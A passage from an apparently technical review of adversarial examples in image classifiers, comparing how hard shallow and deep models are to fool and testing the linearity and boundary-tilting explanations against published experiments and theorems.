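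A noise probe is a poor measure of how hard a classifier is to attack. It starts from an image that has already fooled the classifier and tests how easily noise undoes the attack. A classifier that can be fooled by very small distortions could still do well on this test if its adversarial images easily lost their wrong labels. Tabacof and Valle also scaled the noise to the size of each distortion, so classifiers fooled by smaller distortions were tested with weaker noise.

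The shape of each classifier's boundary and how far the search overshot it may explain the crossover. Strong noise can move at most half of the copies back across logistic regression's flat boundary, but it can move more back across the convolutional network's boundary, which can curve. Under weak noise the overshoot matters most, and the search may have stopped closer to the boundary for logistic regression, where it cannot get stuck. Tabacof and Valle did not report the overshoot, so this remains a guess.

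### The size of the distortions

The size of the distortion that fools a classifier is a more direct measure. The table gives Tabacof and Valle's averages over 125 adversarial images per classifier, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The last column converts the spread (the standard deviation of the pixel changes) into the total length of the distortion, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Classifier | Test error (%) | Mean pixel change | Spread of pixel changes | Total length |
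|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.5 | 30.7 | 18.3 ± 11.3 | 2.0 |
| Convolutional network | 0.8 | 27.5 | 23.0 ± 9.4 | 2.5 |
| OverFeat | 14.2 (top five) | 118.4 | 1.9 ± 2.0 | 2.9 |

The lengths exclude each distortion's mean because it probably includes the average brightness that Tabacof and Valle subtracted from every pixel before classification, for the MNIST classifiers as well as for OverFeat. Adding this constant back would raise the mean without changing the distortion's spread.

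The average pixel in MNIST's training images has a brightness of about 33.3. Subtracting that from the two MNIST means gives −2.6 and −5.8, a slight darkening that agrees with the faint erasing of strokes Tabacof and Valle saw in the distortions. A true brightening of 30 levels would have turned the black background visibly grey.

This correction changes the result of the comparison. If the printed means were real, combining mean and spread would give a distortion size of about 36 levels per pixel for both MNIST classifiers. Without the offset, the sizes are about 18.5 levels for logistic regression and 23.7 for the convolutional network. The deep network then needs distortions 28% larger, so it is harder to fool by this measure, contrary to the abstract.

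The gap is modest compared with the variation between images. If the ± figures are standard deviations and the distortion sizes roughly follow bell curves, a randomly chosen distortion for the convolutional network would be larger than one for logistic regression about five times out of eight. But the difference between the averages is 3.6 times its standard error, so the random choice of digits is unlikely to explain it.

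For logistic regression, the search can find the shortest distortion to the chosen label, but for the convolutional network it may settle for a longer one, which would make the network look more resistant than it is. But Tabacof and Valle attacked only digits that the classifier had labelled correctly. If misclassified digits are counted as needing no distortion, the average spreads fall to 16.9 and 22.8, and the gap widens from 26% to 35%.

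The experiments also included only one convolutional network. Logistic regression has a convex training problem, so a second run would produce nearly the same classifier, but a second convolutional network might have noticeably different boundaries. Depth was also one of several differences between the two classifiers. For example, only the deep network used dropout, a form of regularisation that switches off random units during training.

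### Depth and weight decay

Szegedy and colleagues had already attacked three softmax regressions on MNIST, although Tabacof and Valle present their own shallow classifier as an addition to that earlier work. Szegedy and colleagues attacked no convolutional network on MNIST, but their results allow a better comparison because they varied weight decay as well as depth. The distortions below are averages per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

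| Classifier | Weight decay | Test error (%) | Distortion | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 0.0001 | 7.4 | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Softmax regression | 0.01 | 9.4 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Softmax regression | 1 | 20 | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Network, two layers of 100 units | 0.00001 or less | 1.64 | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Network, two layers of 200 units | 0.00001 or less | 1.54 | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder with softmax | 0.000001 | 1.9 | 0.086 | 2.4 |

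Fooling the two networks with hidden layers took distortions within about 6% of the size needed for the softmax regression with the weakest weight decay. Stronger weight decay more than doubled the distortion needed at the same depth. The classifier that was hardest to fool was also the least accurate, misclassifying 20% of the test digits without any distortion, compared with 7.4% for the one with the weakest weight decay.

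Weight decay must achieve this by turning the boundaries, not just by shrinking the weights, because scaling all the weights and constants of a linear classifier leaves its boundaries where they are.

Extreme weight decay turns the boundary between two digits until it lies at right angles to the difference between their mean images. During training, each image x pushes the weights for digit i in proportion to (tᵢ − pᵢ)x, where tᵢ is 1 if the image shows digit i and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to that digit. If heavy weight decay keeps all the weights close to zero, every pᵢ stays near 1/10. With equally common digits, the average push is then proportional to the mean image of digit i minus the mean image of all digits, and the weights settle in that direction. The shortest route across the boundary therefore adds and removes visible parts of an average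 digit. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor's logistic regression for 3s and 7s, whose weights started as a difference of mean images, was likewise harder to fool and less accurate.

Regularisation can help deep networks too. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) reports that stronger weight decay in a neural network trained on MNIST reduced the average size of its input gradients and made it more robust. But the paper warns against using gradient size to compare different kinds of model. A linear support vector machine (SVM), which is trained to find the boundary with the widest margin, may have larger gradients than a neural network without being easier to fool, because the gap between its class scores may be correspondingly larger.

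With weak weight decay, the extra layers in Szegedy and colleagues' networks cut the test error by almost four fifths but left the distance to the nearest wrong label almost unchanged. The autoencoder had a lower test error and a larger distance than the softmax regression. Szegedy and colleagues trained its first layer to reconstruct digits and did not adjust that layer for classification. Its adversarial examples needed 48% more distortion than those of the 100-unit network, although the two networks had similar test errors, so the way a network learns its hidden layers can matter more than whether it has any.

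### Attacks of a fixed size

One can also fix the size of the distortion and count the errors, instead of looking for the smallest distortion that causes one. With FGSM at ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error of a softmax regression on MNIST to 99.9% and that of a deep maxout network to 89.4%. The deep network's average confidence in its mistakes was higher, at 97.6% compared with 79.3% for the softmax regression.

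This test barely distinguishes the classifiers because its perturbation is about four times as long as the average distortion Szegedy and colleagues needed, and at that distance nearly every image has crossed the decision boundary. FGSM can also miss nearby errors when the scores do not change linearly with the input, so 89.4% is a lower bound on the maxout network's vulnerability.

Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same attack to another deep model, a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, which learns to model the digits as well as to classify them. It misclassified 0.88% of ordinary digits and 97.5% of adversarial ones. Its error rate on adversarial digits was 8 percentage points higher than the maxout network's, so two deep models that were both accurate on ordinary digits differed almost as much as the shallow classifier and the maxout network did.

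The shallow classifier did better on images of pure noise. Goodfellow and colleagues generated 10,000 of them and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above one half. The maxout network erred on 98.35% of the images and softmax regression on 59.8%. When they changed only the maxout network's last layer, so that it judged each digit separately, its error rate fell to 68%. The output layer therefore affects this error rate nearly as much as the presence of hidden layers does. Noise images also lie far from any digit, so a classifier's confidence on them doesn't show how close its boundary is to real images.

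*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* compares classifiers that tell 3s from 7s, using a shift that does not depend on any classifier's gradient. The researchers took the difference between the mean images of the two digits, scaled it to a length of 4 and moved every test image that far towards the wrong digit. Some of the shifted images showed a faint trace of the other digit, but people could still read them. The table gives the accuracy of four classifiers before and after the shift.

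| Classifier | Ordinary digits (%) | Shifted digits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2 | 39 |
| Quadratic | 99.3 | 51 |
| Deep network without convolutions | 99.3 | 43 |
| Convolutional network | 99.9 | 76 |

The deep network without convolutions was barely more resistant than the linear classifier, and the quadratic classifier was more resistant than both. Only the convolutional network was clearly more resistant than the rest. In a version of the task with ten digits, where each pixel moved by 0.3 in the direction of the difference between two mean images, accuracy ranged from 2% for the linear classifier to 66% for the convolutional network.

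These results suggest that the type of layer mattered more than the number of layers. They also fit Tabacof and Valle's distortion sizes, since their deep MNIST classifier was convolutional, while Szegedy and colleagues' networks, which showed almost no advantage over softmax regression, were not. The shift is an easy test for a convolutional network, though, because its direction was chosen to be one that is bound to work against an accurate linear classifier when the class means are close together. An attack designed for the convolutional network would find shorter distortions.

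### How far apart the boundaries lie

The same researchers measured the distance to the decision boundary for logistic regression, a linear SVM and a deep network with four hidden layers. From each MNIST test image, they moved in a fixed direction in steps of 0.05 until the label changed. They did this along the gradient direction of an attack, toward the nearest test image of another class, and in a random direction. The boundary was closest in the attack direction and farthest in the random one.

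The deep network's average distance in the attack direction was 1.64. This is almost exactly what Szegedy and colleagues found for their 100-unit network, and slightly less than they found for their least regularised softmax regression.

The researchers then compared where different models changed their labels along the same line. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the image in all three directions. A shallow and a deep classifier trained on the same digits therefore seem to place their boundaries in similar positions. The exception was the attack on the SVM, where the gaps between boundaries in the attack direction were considerably larger. The researchers attributed this to how their SVM handled ten classes, which was to train a separate classifier for each digit against all the others. That choice, which is unrelated to depth, changed the result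 more than replacing logistic regression with a deep network did.

Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, prove that adversarial directions for certain two-layer ReLU networks also work against linear classifiers, but the reverse need not hold. They take this as a sign that attacks on more complex models transfer better. Szegedy and colleagues' transfer results appear to agree, since images made for their two deep networks fooled the least regularised softmax regression much more often than images made for that regression fooled the networks.

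But the asymmetry reverses when the softmax regression has strong weight decay. The version with the strongest weight decay misclassified 21.2% of ordinary training digits, and 21.1% and 23.8% of the images made for the two deep networks. Those images had distortions of about 0.06 per pixel, too small to reach the shallow classifier's boundary, which was 0.14 away on average. Images made for this shallow classifier, with distortions of 0.14, fooled the two deep networks 48% and 47% of the time. Charles and colleagues' theorem is about directions, and two models may share an adversarial direction even if the shortest distortion that fools one is too short to fool the other. In the experiment, the length of the distortion seems to have mattered at least as much as which model had hidden layers.

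### Harder tasks and larger pictures

Tabacof and Valle also suggest that a strong deep model on a complex task is more susceptible than either MNIST classifier. OverFeat's distortions had a spread of 1.9 brightness levels, about a tenth of logistic regression's. But OverFeat needed distortions with the greatest total length of the three models, about 2.9, distributed over far more pixel values.

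Size per pixel is the better guide to whether a person would notice the change. Total length measures the distance to the boundary in pixel space, but the same length is a smaller fraction of a larger space. For OverFeat, a length of 2.9 is 0.7% of the distance from an all-black to an all-white picture, while the distortions for the two MNIST classifiers are 7% and 9% of the corresponding distance. By this measure, OverFeat again looks much easier to fool.

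None of these figures isolates the effect of task difficulty. Between MNIST and ImageNet, the number of classes rises from 10 to 1,000, the images change from handwritten digits to colour photographs, and the network changes too. Separating these effects would require training the same kind of classifier on the same pictures at several resolutions, or with different numbers of classes.

Tabacof's dissertation also compares autoencoders across datasets. He distorted one image so that the network would reconstruct a different one, and measured the distortion as a share of the distance between the two images so that image size would not affect the scale. Autoencoders for MNIST were much more resistant than autoencoders for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Tabacof finds this unsurprising because large, complex models seem more susceptible in general. The architecture again differed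 between datasets, with fully connected layers for MNIST and convolutions for SVHN. Convolutional networks were more resistant in the tests on 3s and 7s, so convolutions are not an obvious explanation for the weakness of the SVHN autoencoders.

### What a hidden layer makes possible

The classifiers in these comparisons had mostly learned from ordinary images. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that depth matters more once training includes adversarial images, because only a network with a hidden layer can keep its scores constant around every training image and still separate the classes. They rely on the universal approximation theorem, by which a network with one large enough hidden layer can approximate any function as closely as desired.

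For example, suppose the training inputs 0 and 2 belong to class A and 1 belongs to class B. A linear classifier cannot separate the classes because its score changes sign at most once. A network with a hidden layer can switch from A to B at 0.5 and back to A at 1.5, so every training input keeps its label under any change smaller than 0.5.

The argument establishes less for data that a linear classifier can separate. To keep its label, an image needs a score on the right side of the boundary, and the score need not be constant. Take one 3 and one 7, and let an attacker change each pixel by up to ε. A linear classifier resists on both images if each margin exceeds ε Σ|wᵢ|. Adding the two conditions gives

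w·(x₃ − x₇) > 2ε Σ|wᵢ|.

If a pixel is white in the 3 and black in the 7, a classifier that puts all its weight on that pixel and sets its threshold halfway between black and white satisfies the conditions for any ε below 0.5. No classifier could do better for that pixel range, because at ε = 0.5 the attacker can turn both images into the same uniform grey. So for two images, the linear classifier is as good as any network. But one set of weights has to classify about 12,000 training images of 3s and 7s, and no single pixel separates them all.

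Adversarial training of a logistic regression model minimizes its loss on worst-case images. Goodfellow and colleagues show that this loss is exactly the ordinary loss with ε Σ|wᵢ| subtracted from every margin. Training can turn the boundary to make the remaining margins larger, but it cannot bend the boundary around difficult images. They also note that if the model is already too simple to fit the data, adversarial training makes the fit worse.

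A deep network can adjust more to adversarial training than a shallow one can. Goodfellow and colleagues adversarially trained a maxout network, using a loss that gave equal weight to ordinary images and fresh FGSM images. With 240 units per layer, its test error on ordinary digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. With 1,600 units per layer, the network overfitted slightly without adversarial training, and its error was 1.14%. With adversarial training and a new rule for when to stop training, its error averaged 0.78% over five runs, so the extra units now helped. The larger network's error on FGSM images also fell, from 89.4% to 17.9%.

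That is evidence that capacity helps, but it does not separate capacity from depth, because Goodfellow and colleagues widened the layers and kept the same general design. They also do not give the smaller network's error on adversarial images after the same training. Weight decay worked less well than adversarial training. Even a coefficient of 0.0025 on the sum of absolute weights in the first layer left the network with more than 5% error on its training images, while adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25.

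They also found more specific evidence that hidden layers matter. In some experiments, they applied adversarial changes during training to the outputs of hidden layers instead of to the pixels. The best of these experiments never included changes to the final hidden layer. Only the output layer follows it, and that layer alone is a linear classifier. When trained to resist such changes, it fitted the data poorly, consistent with the argument about models with no hidden layer.

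It is less clear how much resistance the maxout network gained. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of FGSM images made on the original network, slightly more than when the images were made on the trained network itself. An attack that uses the target's own gradient should normally be stronger. The reversal suggests that part of the effect of training was to make the gradient at the original image a worse guide to nearby errors. If so, a longer search would find more of them. When the trained network failed, its confidence still averaged 81.4%.

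*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* reports similar evidence from the distances between networks' decision boundaries. Along the direction of an attack on an ordinary deep network, that network's boundary was on average 0.32 from the boundary of a second ordinary network and 0.63 from that of an adversarially trained one. Both distances are much smaller than the 1.64 between the images and the first network's boundary. The researchers infer that adversarial training hardly moves the boundary and mainly makes the linear approximation used by the attacks less accurate. A network with a hidden layer may be able to represent a resistant function even if one round of FGSM training doesn't find it.

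Extra capacity can even create a weakness that a simpler model lacks. The same researchers trained a linear and a quadratic classifier on 3s and 7s after altering two pixels at the centre of each image. The two pixels had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s, so their product identifies the digit perfectly, but a linear score cannot use it. The quadratic classifier learned the product, so a change of sign in those pixels could fool it but had no effect on the linear classifier. The usual gradient attack still fooled the linear classifier but no longer worked on the quadratic one. To fool both, an attacker had to combine the two changes.

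## Tests of the linearity hypothesis on linear and deep models

Goodfellow and colleagues claim that linear behaviour in a space with many dimensions is "sufficient to cause adversarial examples". They also claim that networks are "too linear to resist" an attack, so less linear models should be harder to fool. The first claim could be true even if the second is false, because a curved decision boundary can pass as close to an image as a flat one.

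Tanay and Griffin tested the sufficiency claim on classifiers whose scores are exactly linear. Other researchers measured how close to linear deep networks are and tested whether more linear networks are easier to fool.

### Scores that grow with the picture

In the original argument, the change an attacker can make to a linear score grows in proportion to n, the number of pixels. Tanay and Griffin object that the ordinary score w·x is also a sum over n pixels. If the weights and pixel values have the same distribution at every picture size, doubling n doubles both the ordinary score and the change an attacker can make, so a larger picture gives the attacker no advantage.

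Tanay and Griffin tested the linearity hypothesis by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side, which multiplies the number of dimensions by 51. They filled in the new pixels by interpolation, added random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel to both sizes and trained a linear SVM on each. Both SVMs misclassified 2.7% of digits. They then moved the test digits straight towards the decision boundary until 99% were misclassified. This took a total length of 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones, or 0.164 and 0.155 per pixel, so the visible size of the change was almost the same.

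Interpolation adds pixels without adding detail, so enlarged digits are not a good model of high-resolution photographs. But the experiment shows that more pixels alone do not necessarily make a linear classifier easier to fool.

### A linear classifier without adversarial images

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a dataset on which a linear classifier has no adversarial images. The left half of each 100-by-100-pixel image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class separated the classes perfectly, with weights near zero on the left half and roughly equal weights on the right.

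To reach this classifier's boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey. An image just past the boundary looks like a mixture of the two classes, and one well past it looks like a real member of the other class. The dot-product formula still applies, so if each weight on the right half is 1, a change of ε per pixel shifts the score by 5,000ε. But a typical score is 2,500 away from the threshold, so the attacker needs ε = 0.5, half the range from black to white.

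The example refutes the sufficiency claim if the claim means that every linear classifier with enough inputs has adversarial images. Goodfellow and colleagues also state it more cautiously, that a linear model "can have" them, which the example does not contradict. But the example does show that one cannot predict from their argument which linear classifiers are vulnerable.

Tanay and Griffin also doubt that we can learn much about deep networks from the linear classifiers for 3s and 7s. The changes that fool those classifiers are easy to see and resemble the average 3 minus the average 7. The change that made GoogLeNet misclassify a panda as a gibbon was invisible in the image and looked like noise when viewed separately.

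### Boundary tilting

Real images vary in only some directions in pixel space. Training constrains a classifier's boundary where it passes between the classes, but has little effect on its tilt in directions where the images hardly vary. Tanay and Griffin argue that the boundary can tilt in those directions until it lies very close to the images, while still separating the classes well.

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), with one class at (−1, 0) and the other at (1, 0). Only x₁ distinguishes the classes, and the boundary x₁ = 0 is at a distance of 1 from both. Tilting the boundary to x₁ + 10x₂ = 0 leaves both labels unchanged, because x₂ is zero for both inputs, but reduces the distance to about 0.1. The shortest change that reaches the tilted boundary moves (1, 0) to about (0.99, −0.10), which hardly affects x₁.

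Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt against the nearest-centroid classifier, which computes the mean image of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the closer mean. Its boundary lies halfway between the two means, at right angles to the line joining them. The deviation angle δ is the angle between this classifier's weight vector and that of the classifier under study. If the means are a distance D apart and the boundary passes through their midpoint, each mean is at a distance from the boundary of

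(D/2) cos δ.

This distance is greatest at δ = 0, falls to half its maximum at 60° and approaches zero as δ nears 90°. In the example with two numbers, the tilted boundary has a deviation angle of 84°.

They arrive at the same angle from a definition of how strong adversarial images are. The mirror image of a picture is the point equally far away on the other side of the boundary. If the mirror images of each class are exactly the members of the other class, the classifier has no adversarial images. The set of half-black and half-white pictures meets this condition, since mirroring turns a black half white. For other classifiers, let i and j be the mean images of the two classes and m(i) the mirror image of i. The strength is

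arctan(‖j − m(i)‖ / ‖i − m(i)‖).

It is zero when the mirror image of one mean is the other mean, and it approaches 90° as the boundary gets close to i. When the boundary passes through the midpoint, the strength equals δ.

A large tilt may reduce accuracy only slightly. Tanay and Griffin calculate the share of labels that change when the data are normally distributed in each direction. If the variance is a million times smaller in the direction of the tilt than in the weight vector's original direction, increasing the vector's angle from the original direction from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels. If the original direction joins the two class means, the same tilt brings the boundary about six times closer to them.

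The region on the far side of a tilted flat boundary, where an image gets the wrong label, is still a half-space. Tilting brings this region closer to real images without shrinking it, so adversarial images can be very close to the originals and still belong to a large region.

### Varying the regularisation of an SVM

Overfitting can cause such a tilt. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of their half-black and half-white pictures with pure noise, which has no meaningful label, so even the best classifier would misclassify about 2.5% of the pictures. With suitable regularisation, an SVM's boundary tilted by only about 3°. Without regularisation, the boundary tilted by 87° and the SVM classified every training picture correctly, including the noise. Although this SVM was linear, the changes that fooled it were barely visible and looked like noise, as they do for GoogLeNet.

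They then trained SVMs on MNIST 3s and 7s at seven regularisation strengths, each ten times weaker than the one before. The deviation angle rose from about 4° to 83°, which, by the cosine formula, brings the boundary about eight times closer to the mean digits. Test error was lowest at the fourth setting. At the three weakest settings, training error approached zero while test error rose, a sign of overfitting.

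Tanay and Griffin sorted the directions of pixel space by how much the digits vary along them, to find out where the boundary tilted. At intermediate settings, the weights were concentrated mostly in high-variance directions. At the three weakest settings, they shifted towards low-variance ones and began to look like noise. They were never concentrated in directions with no variance, which cannot help an SVM fit its training images.

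Tanay and Griffin suggest that overfitting also explains the adversarial images of deep networks, through a non-linear form of tilting, but they did not test this on a deep network. Their own results suggest that overfitting is not the only cause of tilting, since an SVM that did well on new digits was still strongly tilted. When they rescaled every pixel to have the same variance before training, the SVM's test error fell slightly, to 1.2%, but its boundary tilted by about 86°, more than in any of the seven earlier runs. The rescaling magnified pixels at the edge of the picture that hardly vary, and the SVM gave them very large weights.

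### Random starting weights

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, defend the claim that larger pictures make networks easier to fool, but predict slower growth than Goodfellow and colleagues did. Before training, engineers give a network random weights, and they make these weights smaller when there are more inputs, so that the outputs stay about the same size. With d inputs, a typical weight is about 1/√d. An attack that changes each input by ε can then shift the output by about

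ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d.

For example, if typical inputs are about 1 in size, so is the output. An attacker who changes each input by 0.01 can shift the output by about 0.44 for a CIFAR-10 picture of 32 by 32 pixels, and by about 3.5 for a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels. The larger shift is enough to reverse the sign of most outputs.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, before training, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient grows with √d for most standard ReLU networks, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. To test whether this growth persists after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of weights at each size. The networks were equally accurate on ordinary pictures, but the sum still grew with √d, and the same change per pixel fooled the networks more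 often on larger pictures. Adversarial training weakened this effect and eventually removed it, although by then accuracy on ordinary pictures had started to fall. The effect was much the same when they used high-resolution ImageNet photographs shrunk to different sizes.

Tanay and Griffin had found no such effect. The two groups' results differ because they make different assumptions about how the ordinary score grows with the number of pixels, n. Tanay and Griffin assume that it grows in proportion to n, which requires the weights to match the pattern of the image so that their contributions add up. This assumption suits their SVM, whose weights resemble a difference of mean digits. The other group assumes that the score grows only with √n, as it does when weights of a fixed size are random and most of their contributions cancel. The change available to an attacker still grows with n. This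 second assumption suits a network before training.

In a linear classifier, the effects of random starting weights can outlast training. If the training images are enlarged by replacing each pixel with four copies, the copies are equally bright in every image. Each step of ordinary gradient descent therefore changes their four weights by the same amount, and any differences between the starting weights remain. These differences do not affect the score of an enlarged picture, which depends only on the sum of the four weights, but an attacker can exploit them by changing the four pixels separately. In Tanay and Griffin's terms, the boundary is tilted in directions in which the training images never vary. Their SVM avoids this because its regularisation removes any weight that does not help to separate the training images.

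The same thing may happen in convolutional networks, though Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did not test this explanation. They found that gradients were much larger on test images than on training images, and that the gap grew with √d. They suggest that networks may revert to something like their initial behaviour away from the training images.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) also attributes vulnerability to weaknesses in the training process. Networks trained on larger MNIST digits are more vulnerable, but the paper proves that enlarging the digits does not make them fundamentally harder to classify robustly, since a classifier for small digits can be adapted to the enlarged ones.

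### Linear pieces on the way to an adversarial image

These calculations use the gradient at the original image, so they apply to a deep network only if its response stays close to linear over the length of the distortion. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this by counting the linear pieces along the line from an image to its FGSM version. Their method divides the line into pieces on which the first layer is linear, then divides those pieces again for each later layer.

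For ordinarily trained networks, the median ratio of pieces in the FGSM direction to pieces in a random direction was 1.36, and in a quarter of cases it was 0.99 or less.

Sotoudeh and Thakur reject the linearity hypothesis partly because of the number of linear pieces in the network's response. A large number of pieces is weak evidence against near-linearity, because many small kinks can still add up to an almost straight response. If a score's slope changes 100 times, each time by 0.1% up or down at random, the slope typically ends up only about 1% from its starting value.

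They measured an average gradient change of more than 250%, which shows that the kinks were not all small, but this figure includes changes in every direction, not just along the FGSM line. In 784 dimensions, adding a random vector 2.5 times as long as the gradient would typically change the slope along that line by only about a tenth. Real changes in the gradient need not be random, so the slope may vary much more. Their results refute the strict assumption that the gradient is constant or nearly constant, but do not show how straight the response is along the FGSM line.

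### Measuring the response itself

Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, measured the class scores of three ImageNet networks along such lines. They first checked whether the score of an adversarial photograph equals the score of the original plus the score of the distortion alone. It did not, and the two parts seemed unrelated. This tests linearity across all of pixel space, though, because a faint distortion on its own is very far from any photograph.

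They then tested linearity close to the photograph. They doubled the adversarial distortion, drew a straight line from the photograph's original score to its score at the doubled distortion, and measured how well the line predicted the score at the undoubled distortion. The errors were orders of magnitude smaller than in the first test. The first test failed so badly that this is a lenient standard, but the result supports an approximately linear response close to the photograph. At larger distortions, the scores no longer changed at a constant rate.

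Luo and colleagues also applied the distortion only to a box around the main object in each photograph, which reduced accuracy almost as much as the full distortion did. Applying it only to the background left accuracy about 40 percentage points higher. They infer that networks respond linearly to changes in regions that contain a recognised object, but may respond non-linearly elsewhere. They attribute this to ReLU units, which pass on changes only when active.

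The comparison between object and background measures how strongly the network responds, not how linear the response is. A linear score with small weights on the background would give the same result. Luo and colleagues did not trace the response to background changes separately, so the evidence that networks are linear only over the object is weaker than the evidence that they are nearly linear close to the photograph.

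Cropping the adversarial photographs around the object raised AlexNet's accuracy from 0.5% to 78.0%, close to its 78.4% on the original photographs. If the network's response is linear, cropping and resizing changes the distortion so that it no longer matches its weights, while the object remains recognisable. An attacker who knows the crop can design a new distortion for it, but using a different crop restores most of the accuracy.

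### Straighter networks that are harder to fool

Because FGSM is the best attack on a linear two-class score, PGD's advantage over FGSM roughly measures non-linearity. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) compared the two attacks on CIFAR-10, allowing changes of up to 4 brightness levels per pixel. They tested a convolutional network before and after extra training on adversarial images. The table gives its accuracy, in percent, under each attack.

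| Network | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Extra training on adversarial images | 61.0 | 57.2 | 56.9 |

The ordinary network's response is linear enough for one gradient step to fool it on most images, but curved enough for that step to miss errors that PGD finds. After the extra training, a single step works nearly as well as twenty. The network has become more linear and much harder to fool, whereas the comparative claim predicts that a more linear network should be easier to fool.

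Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explain this with a quadratic approximation of the loss, in which upward curvature brings the boundary closer for the same starting slope. Suppose the loss at an image must rise by 1 before the label changes, and its slope in the direction of attack is 1. If the loss rises linearly, the boundary is at a distance of 1. If the slope increases by 4 for every unit of distance, the boundary is at a distance of 0.5.

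They then trained networks with a penalty on changes in the gradient around each training image, without using adversarial images. Accuracy under a 20-step attack with changes of up to 8 brightness levels rose from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 94.9% to 81.2%. Making all the gradients smaller also lowers the penalty, because it reduces the differences between them, so the improvement may not come from straightness alone.

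*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) used a similar penalty to train CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks that were among the most resistant of their time. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) compared the internal outputs of CIFAR-10 networks with a linear prediction from the original image. Adversarially trained networks stayed much closer to the prediction, even in the direction of attack. Sotoudeh and Thakur's finding that such networks have fewer linear pieces is consistent with this result.

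Goodfellow and colleagues based their claim that more linear models are easier to fool partly on RBF networks, whose confidence drops as inputs move away from their templates. Such highly non-linear models may still resist some attacks, but among the convolutional networks in these experiments, the more linear ones were harder to fool.

### One gradient step in a random network

The sufficiency claim has its firmest support in theorems about networks with random weights. Montanari and Wu begin with a network that has one hidden layer,

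f(x) = Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x),

where σ is the non-linear step, the weights aᵢ and wᵢ are Gaussian, and the sign of f(x) is the label. For an input of length √d, they prove that one step along the gradient reverses the label, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of inputs and hidden units grows. The length of the step only has to grow without limit as d increases, however slowly, so it can be tiny compared with √d. The result holds for ReLU and many other choices of σ, and they prove a version for deeper networks.

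The proof is difficult because the gradient and the output depend on the same random weights. Montanari and Wu separate out the part of the weights that determines what the hidden units receive from x. The rest is still random and independent of that part, so they can calculate the output after the step and show that it changes almost linearly.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, extend this line of work to convolutional networks, and their proof shows how much bending the argument can tolerate. Suppose the output at the original image is at most a in size and the gradient has a length of at least C. Suppose also that the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The gradient is then at least 2C/3 long throughout, so following it over that distance changes the output by at least

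(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3,

which is enough to reverse its sign. They show that random convolutional networks meet these conditions with high probability, and that a single gradient step also succeeds. Their theorem requires a fixed number of layers and a smooth non-linear step, which excludes ReLU itself.

The gradients of the trained networks in Sotoudeh and Thakur's study changed far too much to meet such a condition, so the proof would not apply to them, even though FGSM often fools trained networks. The theorems also concern random networks, which have learned nothing, so the output being reversed is arbitrary. The theorems show that near-linearity is enough for adversarial examples when the weights do not match the input, an assumption that Tanay and Griffin's linear examples do not meet.

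### Tabacof and Valle's doubt

Tabacof and Valle write that linearity may not be the whole explanation for adversarial images, because logistic regression, the more linear of their two MNIST classifiers, seemed no more susceptible than the convolutional network. This result counts against the claim that more linear models are easier to fool, but not against the claim that linearity is enough to make a model vulnerable, since their search found adversarial images for logistic regression too.

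Their evidence against the comparative claim is also weak. After correction for the probable brightness offset, their figures show that logistic regression needed slightly smaller distortions than the convolutional network, as the claim predicts. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues provide a better comparison, because they tested networks before and after extra training without changing the architecture.

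A single logistic regression cannot represent linear classifiers in general. Tanay and Griffin trained seven linear SVMs to separate 3s from 7s, and changing only the regularisation altered the distance from the mean digits to the boundary by a factor of about eight. The convolutional network's distortions were only 28% larger than those of logistic regression, so a different regularisation strength could easily have reversed the order of the two classifiers.

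## Counting the directions that lead to misclassification

A trace along one line can't show whether wrong labels fill a wide region or a long, thin tube. Warde-Farley and Goodfellow added a second dimension by colouring flat slices of pixel space around test images. Later researchers found about 25 perpendicular directions that lead to a wrong label for MNIST digits. They also found that an attacker can succeed by controlling almost any tenth of the dimensions, which seems hard to reconcile with the first result.

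### Slices through pixel space

Warde-Farley and Goodfellow's slices come from their chapter in *Perturbations, Optimization, and Statistics* (2016), edited by Hazan, Papandreou and Tarlow. Each slice is centred on an original image. *DeepAdversaries* (2021) explains that the horizontal axis follows the direction of an attack and the vertical axis is perpendicular to it. Every point of the slice is an image, coloured by the label the network gives it. Researchers call these pictures church window plots, after stained glass.

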